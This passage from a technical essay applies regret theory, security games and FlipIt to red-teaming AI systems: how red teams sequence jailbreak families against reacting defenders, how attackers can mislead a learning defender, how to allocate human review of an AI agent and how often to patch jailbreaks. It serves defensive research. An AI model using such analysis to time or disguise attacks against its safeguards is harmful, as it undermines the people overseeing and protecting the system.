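Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues construct an opponent against which the player's loss is at least of order T^(2/3). The opponent subtracts 1 for each switch but otherwise ignores the player's history. The payoffs of two options rise and fall together at random, with one always better by T^(−1/3). Staying with one option reveals only the shared movement, so the player needs about T^(2/3) switches to find out which option is better. A player who makes fewer switches cannot tell, and loses about T^(−1/3) in each of T rounds. Either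 way, the loss is of order T^(2/3). This proof lets payoffs drift without a fixed limit, but Dekel, Ding and colleagues obtained the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for payoffs between 0 and 1 in *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013).

Seeing more results doesn't necessarily help. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, prove nearly the same lower bound for an opponent with a memory of one round, even if the player sees how every option would have done in each round. A red team with perfect logs could therefore face the same problem, because the logs show what would have worked against the defender's state at the time, but not how the defender would have reacted to a different history.

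*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) improves on plain blocks, reducing the regret by a factor of order (log T)^(2/3), by switching at random times within blocks and giving more weight to results close to a switch. Shared movements in the payoffs have little time to develop between the rounds just before and just after a switch, so those results give a cleaner comparison. But Gan assumes the payoffs are fixed in advance. Against a defender who reacts, the team may have to discard the results just after a switch, which are among those this method weights more heavily.

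### When the two kinds of regret conflict

A team might hope to keep both kinds of regret low. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, argue that this is sometimes impossible, using an opponent whose payoffs depend on the player's last three choices:

- If the previous two choices differ, the player earns 0 whatever the current choice is.
- If all three choices are the same, the player earns 1/2.
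- If the previous two are the same and the current one is different, the player earns 1.

A player who never switches gets a reward of 1/2 per round and has zero policy regret. But the player's ordinary regret grows by 1/2 per round, because it is calculated as if the other option would surprise the defender every round, for a reward of 1. A player who switches every round gets no reward but has zero ordinary regret, because after two different choices every option gives a reward of zero.

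With exactly these payoffs, a player can keep both kinds of regret low by switching every second round, which earns 1 and 0 in turn and averages 1/2. If the payoff for a surprise drops from 1 to 0.8, switching every second round averages only 0.4, and any play with low regret of one kind has high regret of the other.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also prove that the conflict disappears when both sides use stable learning rules with low ordinary regret. A rule is stable if changing the opponent's last few moves would barely change the rule's next choice. EXP3 is stable, and a defender who gradually shifts monitoring from one family to another might be, but a defender who closes a family the day after a report is not. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) takes a related approach, allowing the opponent unlimited memory but limiting the total size of its reactions to order √T. A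 defender who cut a rate from 0.60 to 0.06 every week would eventually exceed any such limit.

### Defenders who follow a fixed rule

The T^(2/3) results allow payoffs both to change over time and to depend on the player's past choices. If the defender always reacts the same way, the team can learn how it reacts.

Malik and colleagues study tallying bandits, in which an option's payoff depends only on how often the player has used it in a recent window. The defender who covers last week's family fits this model. Without noise, the team could use each family for two weeks in a row to learn its uncovered and covered rates, then calculate the best sequence. These eight weeks would produce 154 successes, compared with 102 from always using A, and the team could then alternate between A and B. For noisy results, Malik and colleagues give a rule whose complete policy regret grows only as √T, up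 to logarithmic factors.

An opponent with limited memory and a fixed rule can still be hard to learn if it lacks such a simple structure. Malik and colleagues also describe a game with two options in which the opponent rewards the player only after the player has entered a secret sequence of m − 1 choices, like a password. Finding the sequence takes on the order of 2^m rounds.

In June 2026, Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extended the √T rate to games in which each side sees only part of a changing situation. This is closer to red teaming, where the team may not see the defender's settings. Play consists of episodes, and in each one the learner follows a policy that can respond to what it observes along the way. The opponent's reaction depends on the learner's last m policies, through a rule that never changes and that varies smoothly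 with them. The algorithm works in four steps:

1. Keep every model of the game and the opponent that fits the data so far reasonably well.
2. Choose the policy with the highest payoff under the most favourable of these models.
3. Run it for m − 1 warm-up episodes and discard the results.
4. Continue for a limited number of episodes, at most 2 the first time, 4 the next and so on, but stop as soon as the results contradict the chosen model.

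The warm-up gives the opponent time to settle, so the data the learner keeps reflect the opponent's reaction to one steady policy. The algorithm must stop early when needed, because otherwise it could stay with a badly chosen policy for a fixed share of the campaign. Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on √T growth. The improvement over T^(2/3) is possible because the opponent's rule never changes, so old data remain useful.

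The benchmark is again the best fixed policy, but a policy can include more than one attack. If an episode lasted two weeks, "A, then B" could be a single policy. Arora's result is purely theoretical, and the planning in step 2 is intractable in general.

### Do real patches fade?

Block play works because the defender forgets. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows that some forgetting is necessary when the benchmark includes strategies that react to the opponent. It also warns that a short memory window may not be enough, because a player's recent actions can carry information about earlier events. For example, a defender who adds a rule for last week's report to last week's filter looks back only one week, but the filter contains a rule for every report the team has made.

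Most patches probably accumulate rather than fade. Sangfor checks each update against earlier threats before releasing it. The regressions in Anthropic's and Google's models appeared in new releases, and there is no sign that they happened because red teams had stopped using the attacks. Staff attention, temporary account restrictions and emergency filters are more likely to fade, the filters because the defender removes them when they block too many harmless users.

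Even when reactions fade, they may fade too slowly for block play to be practical. Arora also analyses opponents whose memory of past policies shrinks by a constant factor γ each episode, and sets the warm-up at about log(2T)/(1 − γ) episodes. If an episode is a week and the campaign lasts 100 weeks, the warm-up is 11 weeks when the memory halves weekly, and 53 weeks when 90% of it survives each week. The team would have to repeat this warm-up every time it changed its policy.

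Learning is still possible when patches accumulate. The opponent in the impossibility proof punishes every family forever because of one early choice, but a permanent patch usually affects only the reported family and perhaps some related ones. The rules for rotting bandits can work because the effect is limited in this way.

A red team can check which kind of defence it faces by using A in week 1, switching to B in week 2, and trying A ten times in week 3. At least three of the ten attempts would succeed about 99% of the time if A's success rate had recovered to 0.60, but only about 2% of the time if it were still 0.06. If A recovers without a release in between, the protection has probably lapsed.

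### What holding an attack fixed means for a red team

A block shows what a persistent attacker would achieve after the defence reacts, which a team that changes attacks every week may never find out. The block has to last longer than the defender takes to react. If the defender needs three weeks, a two-week block on A would record only the 60% success rate from before the reaction.

The block's average can also mislead. In a two-week block, A succeeds 60% of the time in the first week and 6% in the second, so the average is 33%, which is far from the rate in either week. EXP3 needs only the average, but a report to the defender should give the rates before and after the reaction separately.

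Repeating the same attack is most wasteful when patches are permanent, since a few probes are enough to confirm a fix. A long run of the same attack makes more sense against monitoring, where the aim is to find out whether sustained use leads to more flags, slower responses or an account ban.

Blocks also make the team predictable. EXP3 still chooses at random at the start of each block, but after the first round the defender can tell what is coming for the rest of the block. The guarantee still holds, because the fixed attack in the benchmark is just as predictable, but block play poorly imitates an outsider who changes techniques to avoid detection. The best fixed attack is a reasonable benchmark if the owner is worried about attackers with a single technique. If attackers can rotate between several, the team should also test rotating plans, since a defence that holds A to a 6% success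 rate can still let through half of the attempts that alternate between A and B.

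## What security games say about the defender's side

An attacker who alternates between two attack families can easily exploit a defender who always watches for last week's family. Research on security games studies how a defender with fewer guards than places to protect can do better.

### One reviewer and two attack surfaces

In the standard game, the defender commits to a mixed strategy, which sets the probability that each target is guarded, called its coverage. The attacker learns the coverage by watching, then chooses one target without knowing where the guards will be that day. Besides the Los Angeles airport police, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service use algorithms based on this game, as Balcan, Blum and colleagues note in *Commitment Without Regrets* (2015).

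Suppose a company has one human reviewer, who can watch either an AI agent's payments or its calendar access each day. An unwatched attack on payments does damage of 4 and one on the calendar does damage of 1, while a watched attack does none. The attacker gains whatever the company loses, so the game is zero-sum. If the reviewer watches payments with probability c, the expected loss is:

- 4(1 − c) if the attacker chooses payments
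- c if the attacker chooses the calendar, which is unwatched whenever the reviewer is on payments

The attacker picks the surface with the larger expected loss. Raising c lowers the first loss and raises the second, so the company does best when the two are equal, at c = 0.8. The expected loss is then 0.8 whichever surface the attacker chooses.

With an even split, the defender would lose 2, because the attacker would always choose payments. By watching payments every day, the defender would lose only 1. Randomising therefore helps only if the probabilities are about right.

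In a zero-sum game, the company needs to know only its own losses to choose its best coverage. If attackers value the targets differently from the company, the best coverage also depends on the attackers' values, which the company usually has to learn from their behaviour.

### Learning against unknown attackers

Balcan and colleagues study this learning problem over T rounds. In each round, the defender sets its coverage, and an attacker of one of k known types attacks whichever of n targets is best for that type. The types may arrive in any order. Regret compares the defender's performance with that of the best fixed coverage in hindsight, accounting, as policy regret does, for how each attacker would have responded to it.

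Ordinary learning rules choose from a finite list, but there are infinitely many possible coverages. The defender's payoff can also jump when a tiny change in coverage makes an attacker switch targets. Balcan and colleagues solve this in three steps:

1. Divide the possible coverages into regions in which each attacker type always chooses the same target.
2. Within a region, the defender's payoff changes linearly with coverage, so some corner of the region is at least as good as any point inside it (or a point very close to the corner is, if the corner itself makes an attacker switch).
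3. Run an ordinary learning rule on the corners.

If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, the regret is at most of order √(Tn²k log(nk)). If the defender sees only which target was attacked, the bound is of order T^(2/3) × nk × log^(1/3)(nk). In that case, the defender uses a few rounds in each block to test particular coverages and estimates how common each type is from the attackers' responses.

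The main obstacle is computation, because the method keeps a running score for each corner and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of targets and types. In general, finding the best coverage is NP-hard even against a single known type of attacker. Chen, Ji and Han (2026), in *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, avoid listing the corners by adding random noise to the record of past attackers and passing the resulting problem to an optimisation solver.

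In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also allow several attackers at once, each of whom may hit several targets. The number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one hits can change from round to round. Their rule keeps regret to order √T even if the defender sees only how many attacks hit each target, and they prove that no rule can improve on this order. The gain over T^(2/3) comes from using every round's result. The payoff of any candidate coverage is a known combination of the payoffs of a few basic coverages, so each round provides information about all the candidates.

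This guarantee can still take a long time to become useful. With four targets, four attacker types, one attack per round and payoffs between −1 and 1, their strongest bound is about 23√T. Average regret could be as high as 0.72 per round after 1,000 rounds, and the bound falls to 0.1 only after about 52,000 rounds, or about 1,000 years of weekly decisions. With a decision every minute it would take five weeks, but the model assumes that attackers study each new coverage, which they could hardly do in a minute. These are worst-case figures, and actual learning may be much faster.

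The result also assumes that the defender knows every target and every attacker type's payoffs, and that attackers always make their best response. With limited feedback, it further assumes that the sequence of attackers is fixed before play begins. Attackers may react to current coverage, but the defender's earlier choices cannot affect which attackers appear or how many targets they attack.

Knowing the possible types is essential. Balcan and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on the types, the defender's regret can be at least T/2, even if the defender learns each attacker's type afterwards. The proof uses one guard and three targets:

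1. Attacks on target 2 do no harm, so the guard covers target 1 with probability p and target 3 otherwise.
2. Each attacker chooses target 2 only if p lies in a certain interval. Otherwise the attacker chooses target 1 or 3, and the defender loses 1.
3. The first attacker's interval is half of the range from 0 to 1, the second attacker's is half of that half, and so on, with each half chosen at random.
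4. The defender has to guess the correct half every time, so it loses an average of 1/2 per round. But some value of p lies in all the intervals, and a defender who had used it throughout would have lost nothing.

### Attackers who respond to past patrols

Attackers don't always respond to the defender's current strategy. *When Security Games Go Green* (Fang, Stone and Tambe, 2015) introduced green security games to model poachers and illegal fishers, who attack often and spend little time on surveillance. In the model, these attackers respond to a weighted average of the defender's coverage in recent rounds.

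In one security-game example, a ranger guards one of two equally valuable areas each day, and poachers change their plans every two weeks. After a year of random patrols, the poachers divide their snares evenly, so the ranger catches half. The ranger can do better over a month by first guarding only area 1 for two weeks. This still catches half the snares, but it leads the poachers to move them all to area 2. The ranger then guards only area 2 for two weeks and catches every snare, which raises the month's average to 75%. The ranger is exploiting the poachers' delay in responding, much as a red team exploits a delay when it alternates between A and B. This tactic stops working once the poachers expect the switch.

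Planning only a little way ahead can fail badly. Fang and colleagues describe a defender who plans two rounds at a time and whose best plan is always a small gain now and a large catch in the next round. The defender therefore keeps postponing the large catch until the end of the game. The researchers suggest repeating a short cycle of strategies instead. If attackers respond only to the previous round, the best cycle of M strategies earns at least about 1 − 1/M of the highest possible total in a long game.

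An AI company could rotate human review between its products in the same way, but this would work only if outsiders were slow to notice each change. Attackers probably notice sooner when they share working jailbreaks online.

Some evidence suggests that real poachers respond to past patrols. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, analysed seven years of data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, including 138,000 GPS points from patrols. More patrolling in an area predicted less poaching there in the next period, while more patrolling in neighbouring areas predicted more. The second finding suggests that patrols move some poaching elsewhere. But rangers choose where to patrol, so they may have patrolled more around places where poaching was already rising.

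The field trials tested only whether a model could predict poaching risk. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) sent rangers to areas of high, medium and low predicted risk in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, without telling them which level each area had. The table combines both Murchison trials and gives the first Srepok trial. A cell is one square kilometre, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

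| Park and predicted risk | Patrolled cells with poaching | Distance patrolled | Cells with poaching per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison, high | 23 of 54 | 269 km | 8.6 |
| Murchison, medium | 12 of 55 | 115 km | 10.4 |
| Murchison, low | 3 of 23 | 58 km | 5.2 |
| Srepok, high | 14 of 42 | 104 km | 13.5 |
| Srepok, medium | 5 of 40 | 111 km | 4.5 |
| Srepok, low | 0 of 36 | 84 km | 0 |

The Srepok results are more convincing than those from Murchison because rangers put similar effort into all three risk groups. In Murchison, rangers walked much further in the high-risk cells, and the advantage of those cells over medium-risk ones disappears when finds are counted per kilometre. In the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in an average month. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes an earlier eight-month test across 27 areas of Queen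 Elizabeth park, where rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in areas of high predicted risk as in those of low predicted risk.

These trials support the predictions of where poachers will strike. They did not compare game-theoretic patrols with ordinary ones, so they provide little evidence that mixed strategies reduce poaching.

### Misleading a defender who learns

A defender who learns from attacks can learn the wrong thing. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds, while the attacker gains 3 from A and 1 from B.

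If the defender knows this, it covers A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker then expects 0.75 from either target, so the defender can draw the attack to A by covering A very slightly less. The defender's expected loss is 1/4.

If the attacker instead behaves throughout as if A were also worth only 1, the defender learns that an even split is best. The attacker still attacks A, which is consistent with the false preferences, and now expects 1.5. The defender's loss doubles to 1/2. The defender can't detect the deception from the attacker's behaviour, because an attacker who really valued the targets equally could behave the same way.

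Gan and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for such an attacker to make the defender learn its own maximin strategy, the one that limits its loss against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have calculated this strategy without learning. In the example of payments and the calendar, the company already uses its maximin strategy, so a deceptive attacker cannot push the expected loss above 0.8.

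The defender can respond by deviating slightly from the coverage that looks best given what it has learned. Suppose it reduces coverage of B a little whenever an even split looks best. An attacker who pretends to value both targets equally must then attack B to keep up the pretence, which earns about 0.5, less than the 0.75 from behaving honestly.

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies the same incentive in far-sighted agents, who may accept a worse result now to mislead a learner and benefit later. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026), however, gives an example in which manipulation reduces the learner's regret by partly correcting a bias in its estimates.

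A red team could probably mislead a defender in the same way without intending to. Suppose outsiders value A three times as much as B, as in the example from Gan and colleagues, but a red team probes both equally because it wants a complete report. If the defender treats those probes as evidence of what attackers want, it will split its protection evenly and lose 1/2 per outside attack instead of 1/4. This is an inference from the model rather than a measured effect. The error would usually be smaller than one a deceptive attacker could cause, because a red team doesn't choose its probes to do the most damage.

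Automated selection can create the same problem. Microsoft's CART aimed most of its tests at two risk categories after early successes there. A defender who assigned reviewers by number of reports would concentrate them on those two categories, even if outsiders cared more about others.

Unlike a hostile attacker, a red team can explain its choices. It should report how many attempts it made with each attack family, not only the successes, and why it chose those families. The resulting success rates show how easily each attack works. The defender needs other evidence, such as logs of real attacks, to find out what outsiders want.

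Small samples can also mislead a defender without any deception. In another example from Fang and colleagues, an attacker chooses nearly at random between two almost equally guarded targets. A defender who fits a model to a single attack by maximum likelihood will conclude that the attacker always prefers the better-guarded target or always prefers the less-guarded one, depending on which was attacked. Fang and colleagues recommend keeping a probability distribution over possible attackers instead of a single best guess.

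Failed searches need similar care. The model that Xu, Gholami and colleagues used combines several classifiers. All of them keep every record of poaching, but they ignore empty records from lightly patrolled cells to different degrees. A defender could likewise give little weight to an attack family's failures when the red team made only a few attempts.

### How far the analogy holds

Security games fit the allocation of human review fairly well because reviewers are scarce, some failures do far more damage than others, and a predictable schedule leaves gaps. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes using these games at three stages in the life of a language model, though as directions for research rather than tested methods. Security games address where to put limited effort, while games such as FlipIt address how often to act.

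Automatic monitoring fits less neatly, because a classifier can check every request. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) therefore replace the limit on guards with a cost for false alarms. If a flagged attack earns nothing, the defender can hold the attacker's expected gain to G by flagging an attack worth v with probability

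1 − G/v

whenever v is greater than G. With G at 0.8, this gives 80% for an attack worth 4 and 20% for one worth 1, the same as the reviewer's coverage. The difference is that the reviewer's time determines G in one case and the cost of false alarms determines it in the other.

Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate this with 284,807 credit card transactions. The best strategy flagged a €700 payment about 90% of the time when blocking a genuine payment cost the bank 0.6% of the amount, but only about 10% of the time when it cost 7.4%. An AI company that loses many customers by wrongly refusing requests would likewise have to let more attacks through.

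Random checks are much weaker if attackers can keep trying. The 0.8 limit on expected damage in the reviewer example applies to each attack, so ten attacks can do expected damage of 8. An attacker who tries payments on ten different days has an 89% chance of getting through at least once. A poacher who meets a ranger may lose equipment or face arrest, but a failed jailbreak has almost no consequences for the attacker unless the defender bans the account or slows it down. Coverage of 80% therefore protects an AI system well only if the defender also penalizes failed attempts.

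The most serious mismatch is that security games have a fixed list of targets with known payoffs. Suppose the agent also has access to source code, where an attack would do damage of 10, but the company hasn't thought of that target. The reviewer never watches source code, so the expected loss is 10 instead of 0.8. If the company had known, it would have watched source code about 71% of the time and payments about 29%, for an expected loss of 2.86. None of the learning rules for repeated security games would find the missing target, because they only choose how to divide coverage among the listed targets.

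The list of targets is more stable if it consists of what an attacker wants, such as money or private data, rather than attack families. A company can usually list those targets and estimate the damage, while new techniques keep appearing. But the model also assumes that a guard stops every attack on a watched target. If the company reviews payments as often as before but a new attack family gets past the reviewer 90% of the time, the expected loss on payments rises from 0.8 to 3.68.

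The company could reserve some of the reviewer's time to look for unlisted surfaces and new techniques. Reserving a fifth of that time would raise the limit on the expected loss at the two known surfaces from 0.8 to 0.96. The company can use the model to calculate this increase, but not the value of the search, because nobody knows how much damage an undiscovered attack would do.

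## How often to patch

How quickly defenders patch determines how long each flaw stays open. It also affects which side adapts to the other, whether attackers can plan around the schedule, and how much a red team can learn about one version before the next replaces it.

### Speed and leadership

Zrnic and colleagues, who argue that the slower side leads, call a defender proactive if it updates more slowly than the attackers and reactive if it updates faster. In their model, the slower side moves once at the start of each epoch, and the faster side then moves many times before the epoch ends. They prove a convergence result for each kind of defender:

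- Proactive: the attackers have time to find nearly their best response to each version. The defender tries slightly different versions, sees how each one does once attackers have adapted, and gradually approaches the best one. Its regret over T epochs grows as T^(3/4), so the average regret shrinks towards zero.
- Reactive: the defender settles on its best response to each attack before the attackers change it. Attackers who learn from experience therefore approach the attack that does best after the defender has responded.

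Leading can be a disadvantage. In a zero-sum game, a player never does worse by moving second and seeing the other's move. In other games, both sides may prefer the attackers to lead. One of the paper's examples shows this with a bank that predicts a score from one feature by linear regression. The feature's true weight is 1, and applicants can inflate the feature by up to 2.

If the bank leads, the applicants inflate by the full 2, so the bank cuts the weight to 0.2. The applicants gain 0.4, and the bank loses 0.4 in accuracy. If the applicants lead, inflating by m makes the bank set the weight at 1/(1 + m²). Their gain, m/(1 + m²), is highest at m = 1, where they gain 0.5 and the bank loses 0.25. Both sides do better than when the bank leads because the applicants inflate less to avoid a stronger correction.

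Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a standard way to build a classifier. In their model, the attackers are people whose true label is negative, such as spammers, and only they alter their features. Whatever the data, neither side does worse when the attackers lead. In simulations where attackers could alter their features a lot and genuine positives made up 10% or 50% of cases, both sides did clearly better when the attackers led. With less room to alter features, or with 90% positives, the order made no difference in the long run.

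If jailbreaks showed a similar effect, outsiders would use a working attack sparingly to avoid triggering a patch. That would help the defender if harm grew with the number of uses, but an attacker needs to get some forbidden instructions only once to do the damage. The logistic model doesn't cover this case, because in that model an attacker's gain rises steadily with the classifier's score.

The convergence results also require one side to move clearly faster than the other. Most apply as the faster side's number of moves per epoch grows without limit. A fixed number of moves per epoch is enough for a proactive defender if attackers improve steadily from where they left off, but if they start over after every update, the defender's extra regret can grow in proportion to T. The attackers must also be no-regret learners, whose average result approaches that of the best fixed choice.

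The theory is a reasonable guide when a red team changes its attacks weekly and a defender patches within a day, but not when an attacking model runs overnight and a classifier retrains every night, because their speeds are too similar. If both sides can choose their speed and both want to lead, each has a reason to slow down, and Zrnic and colleagues note that this could prevent any interaction.

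Reacting quickly can also encourage deception. Haghtalab and colleagues consider an attacker who values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now. If the defender waits D rounds before using what it learns from an attack, misleading the defender can gain the attacker at most

γ^D / (1 − γ)

where each round's payoff is between 0 and 1. The attacker therefore won't give up more than this in any round to mislead. Bringing the limit below 0.1 takes a delay of 5 rounds if γ is 0.5, but 44 rounds if γ is 0.9. The delay also slows the defender's learning.

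This is a reason to take time in judging what attackers want, but a poor reason to leave a reported flaw open, since a working exploit works however the attacker behaves afterwards. A defender can fix the flaw today and still wait a few weeks before moving reviewers from one product to another.

### Paying for control

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, study the timing of moves when neither side knows who is in control. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can pay a cost at any time to take control, but neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who had control only by moving. Each player's benefit is:

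share of time in control − cost per move × moves per unit of time

In the simplest version, both sides move at regular intervals from a random starting point. Let the defender move at rate a and cost k, and the attacker at rate b and cost c. If the defender's moves are cheaper, we can find the equilibrium in three steps:

1. The gap between the defender's moves is 1/a. If b is no greater than a, the attacker moves in a given gap with probability b/a and then holds the resource for half the gap on average. The attacker therefore has control for b/(2a) of the time.
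2. The attacker's benefit is b/(2a) − cb. If a is below 1/(2c), the attacker gains by moving more often, and if a is above it, the attacker should stop. The attacker settles for an intermediate rate only if a = 1/(2c).
3. The defender's benefit is 1 − b/(2a) − ka, which is highest when b = 2ka². Putting in the value of a gives b = k/(2c²).

With move costs of 0.1 for the defender and 0.2 for the attacker, the paper's theorem gives rates of 2.5 and 1.25 moves per unit of time, respectively. The defender has control 75% of the time and the attacker 25%. After subtracting move costs, the defender's benefit is 0.5 and the attacker's is zero. If the unit of time is a 30-day month, the defender moves every 12 days and the attacker every 24, and the defender's cost per move is equivalent to losing control for three days.

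Halving the defender's cost would make the attacker move half as often and raise the defender's control to 87.5%. The defender would not move more often, because its equilibrium rate a depends only on the attacker's cost. Halving the attacker's cost would make both sides move five times a month and share control equally, leaving neither with any benefit. A defender whose opponents automate their attacks therefore has to reduce the cost of its own moves too, or lose some of its control.

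The defender does better still by announcing its rate first. If that rate is slightly more than 2.5 moves a month, an attacker who knows it expects every move to cost more than it gains, and drops out. The defender then has full control and a benefit of almost 0.75, instead of 0.5. This works even if the defender's moves cost up to about 1.87 times as much as the attacker's. The defender therefore gains by leading in FlipIt, unlike in the regression examples.

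FlipIt describes moves that reset everything, such as changing an AI agent's passwords, wiping its memory or rebuilding the isolated machine it runs on. Such resets are worth doing on a schedule because they remove intruders nobody has noticed. A patch usually responds to a report, blocks one family of attacks and stays in place, so FlipIt's rates are a poor guide to how often to patch.

### Fixed and random schedules

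An attacker may find out when the defender last moved. van Dijk and colleagues suggest that an intruder could check by trying a stolen password from time to time. Similarly, an outsider whose jailbreak stops working learns roughly when the patch arrived. If the defender moves on a fixed schedule, the attacker can predict every later move from one such observation, then take control just after each reset and keep it until the next.

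An attacker can learn to exploit a fixed schedule without knowing in advance that it is fixed. In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) trained a program by trial and error to play FlipIt, with no prior information about its opponent. When the defender moved at regular intervals, the program learned to move immediately after each of the defender's moves.

The defender can avoid this by drawing the gaps between moves from an exponential distribution. The chance of a move in the next hour is then the same however long ago the last move was, so an attacker who sees the last move learns nothing about when the next will come. The table uses the same costs as before, 0.1 and 0.2, with gaps in months.

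| Defender's schedule | Attacker sees last move | Defender's control | Defender's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gap of 0.4 | No | 75% | 0.50 |
| Fixed gap of 0.4 | Yes | About 0% | −0.25 |
| Random gap, average 0.4 | Yes | 52% | 0.27 |
| Random gap, average 0.2 | Yes | 100% | 0.50 |
| Minimum wait plus random gap, average 0.36 | Yes | 100% | 0.72 |

A defender who moves at fully random times needs five moves a month to make the attacker give up. If the attacker knows only the rate, slightly more than 2.5 regularly spaced moves a month are enough, about half as many.

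The defender can avoid most of this cost. The last row comes from a simulation in which the defender waits a fixed time of about a week in these units after each move, then a random time averaging three or four days. The attacker still drops out, but the defender makes only about 2.8 moves a month. van Dijk and colleagues found this schedule by searching over possible settings and don't know whether a better one exists.

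If several resources protect the same system, the defender also has to decide whether to reset them together. Laszka, Horvath and colleagues find in *FlipThem* that the defender should reset them independently if the attacker must control every resource at once, and should generally reset them together if the attacker needs only one.

Suppose an attacker controls each of two resources a quarter of the time. If those periods are independent, the attacker controls both about 6% of the time and at least one about 44% of the time. If the periods coincide, both figures are 25%. An AI company might therefore stagger resets of safeguards that an attacker has to defeat together, but simultaneously reset all accounts that give access to the same data.

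### Matching patches in tests to patches in use

When a red team tests a system that is patched rapidly, the patches need to arrive at a realistic point in the team's work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for timing them. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The one in this paper concerns a hypothetical developer who collects jailbreaks from its output filters, the internet and a bounty programme, and retrains the assistant and its filters on them every 24 hours.

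In deployment, someone planning a large attack may need many answers over several weeks but can use only a few a day, because the rest of the work takes time. If the developer patches daily, a universal jailbreak may stop working after the attacker has gotten only a few answers. In a test, a red-teamer with the same jailbreak could get through the whole list of harmful requests in one sitting, before any patch arrives, so daily patching would look almost useless.

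Clymer and colleagues have the developer patch every 24 hours or after a red-teamer completes N harmful queries, whichever comes first. N is the largest number of queries that a real attacker could benefit from in a day. In their example, N is three.

Suppose the list has 30 requests and each jailbreak takes ten hours to find. With only the daily patch, a red-teamer could finish with one jailbreak, after ten hours of searching. With N at 3, each jailbreak covers only three requests, so the red-teamer needs ten jailbreaks and 100 hours, assuming each patch stops one jailbreak without making the next harder to find. A real attacker who used three answers a day would also need ten searches. The developer adds this search time to the time the whole attack would take, then estimates how many people would still be willing to attempt it.

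The result depends heavily on N. If real attackers could use 15 answers a day, they would need only two jailbreaks, and the test would overstate their search time by a factor of five. The developer should therefore set N towards the high end of what experts consider plausible. Retraining may take longer than a red-teamer takes to make three queries, so the developer might have to pause the test while it prepares the patch.

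If red-teamers rarely find a jailbreak, the test provides little evidence about patching, so Clymer and colleagues suggest oversampling the cases where red-teamers find one. The developer edits the jailbreak to make several variants, gives each to a different red-teamer, and records how far each red-teamer gets before a patch stops them.

If two of ten red-teamers find a jailbreak and the developer makes 20 variants of each, the test has 40 observations of patching instead of two. But all 40 come from the same two jailbreaks, so they show how well patches handle those jailbreaks and similar ones, and are much weaker evidence about a new attack family. The developer must also correct for the oversampling. If red-teamers with a jailbreak complete six requests on average, the estimate per red-teamer is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, not 6.

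The safety case also sets a slower deadline, giving the developer one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access if estimated risk is heading above the limit. In one simulation, risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak defeated all the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary and warn that it would be too slow if a jailbreak allowed someone to cause large-scale harm within days.

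### Exposure and information

Immediate patching reduces the time outsiders have to exploit a flaw, but it leaves the red team fewer probes on each version. The table shows this tradeoff for the running example's 100 probes a week. It follows the round structure of Majumdar and Chavan, in which the defender fixes whatever the team found at the end of each round. Each probe has a 5% chance of finding a given easy flaw and a 0.1% chance of finding a given hard one. The last column gives the standard error for a family that gets a quarter of the probes and has a true success rate of 0.40.

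| Time between patches | Probes per version | Expected life of an easy flaw | Expected life of a hard flaw | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14 | 2 days | 71 days | 0.26 |
| 7 days | 100 | 7 days | 74 days | 0.10 |
| 30 days | 429 | 30 days | 86 days | 0.05 |

Daily patching greatly shortens the life of easy flaws, which outsiders are also most likely to find. It makes little difference to hard flaws, because most of their life passes before the red team finds them. More probes would shorten that life more than faster releases would.

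The loss of information matters most for small changes. Ten probes are enough to tell whether a patch cut a family's rate from 0.60 to 0.06. The team would need about 240 probes on each version, or more than two weeks of its whole budget, to detect reliably that the same patch cut another family's rate from 0.40 to 0.28. A team facing daily patches can check that each fix works, but it will miss most side effects.

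Batching also complicates measurement. If ten patches ship together and a family's success rate rises, the team can't tell which patch caused the rise without testing them separately. With immediate release, each version differs from the last by a single change, although the team may not have enough probes to measure that change's effect.

Some flaws justify an immediate release and others don't. As a rough calculation, suppose the defender receives f findings a day, each open flaw does harm h a day, and each release costs r in testing and disruption. If releases are L days apart, a finding waits L/2 days on average, so the daily cost is r/L + fhL/2. The best interval is

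L = √(2r/(fh))

With one finding every five days, harm of 1 a day per flaw and a release cost of 10, this gives a patch every 10 days. If the flaws were 100 times as harmful, it would give a patch every day. A defender with both kinds of flaw could release urgent fixes at once and batch the rest.

### Evidence from software updates

Software companies have patched for decades, so there is more data on the effects of delay. Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, collected public reports on about 350 campaigns by 86 advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that pursue chosen targets over long periods. They then calculated how often different update strategies for five common products, including Microsoft Office and Adobe Flash Player, would have left a company open to these campaigns between 2008 and 2020.

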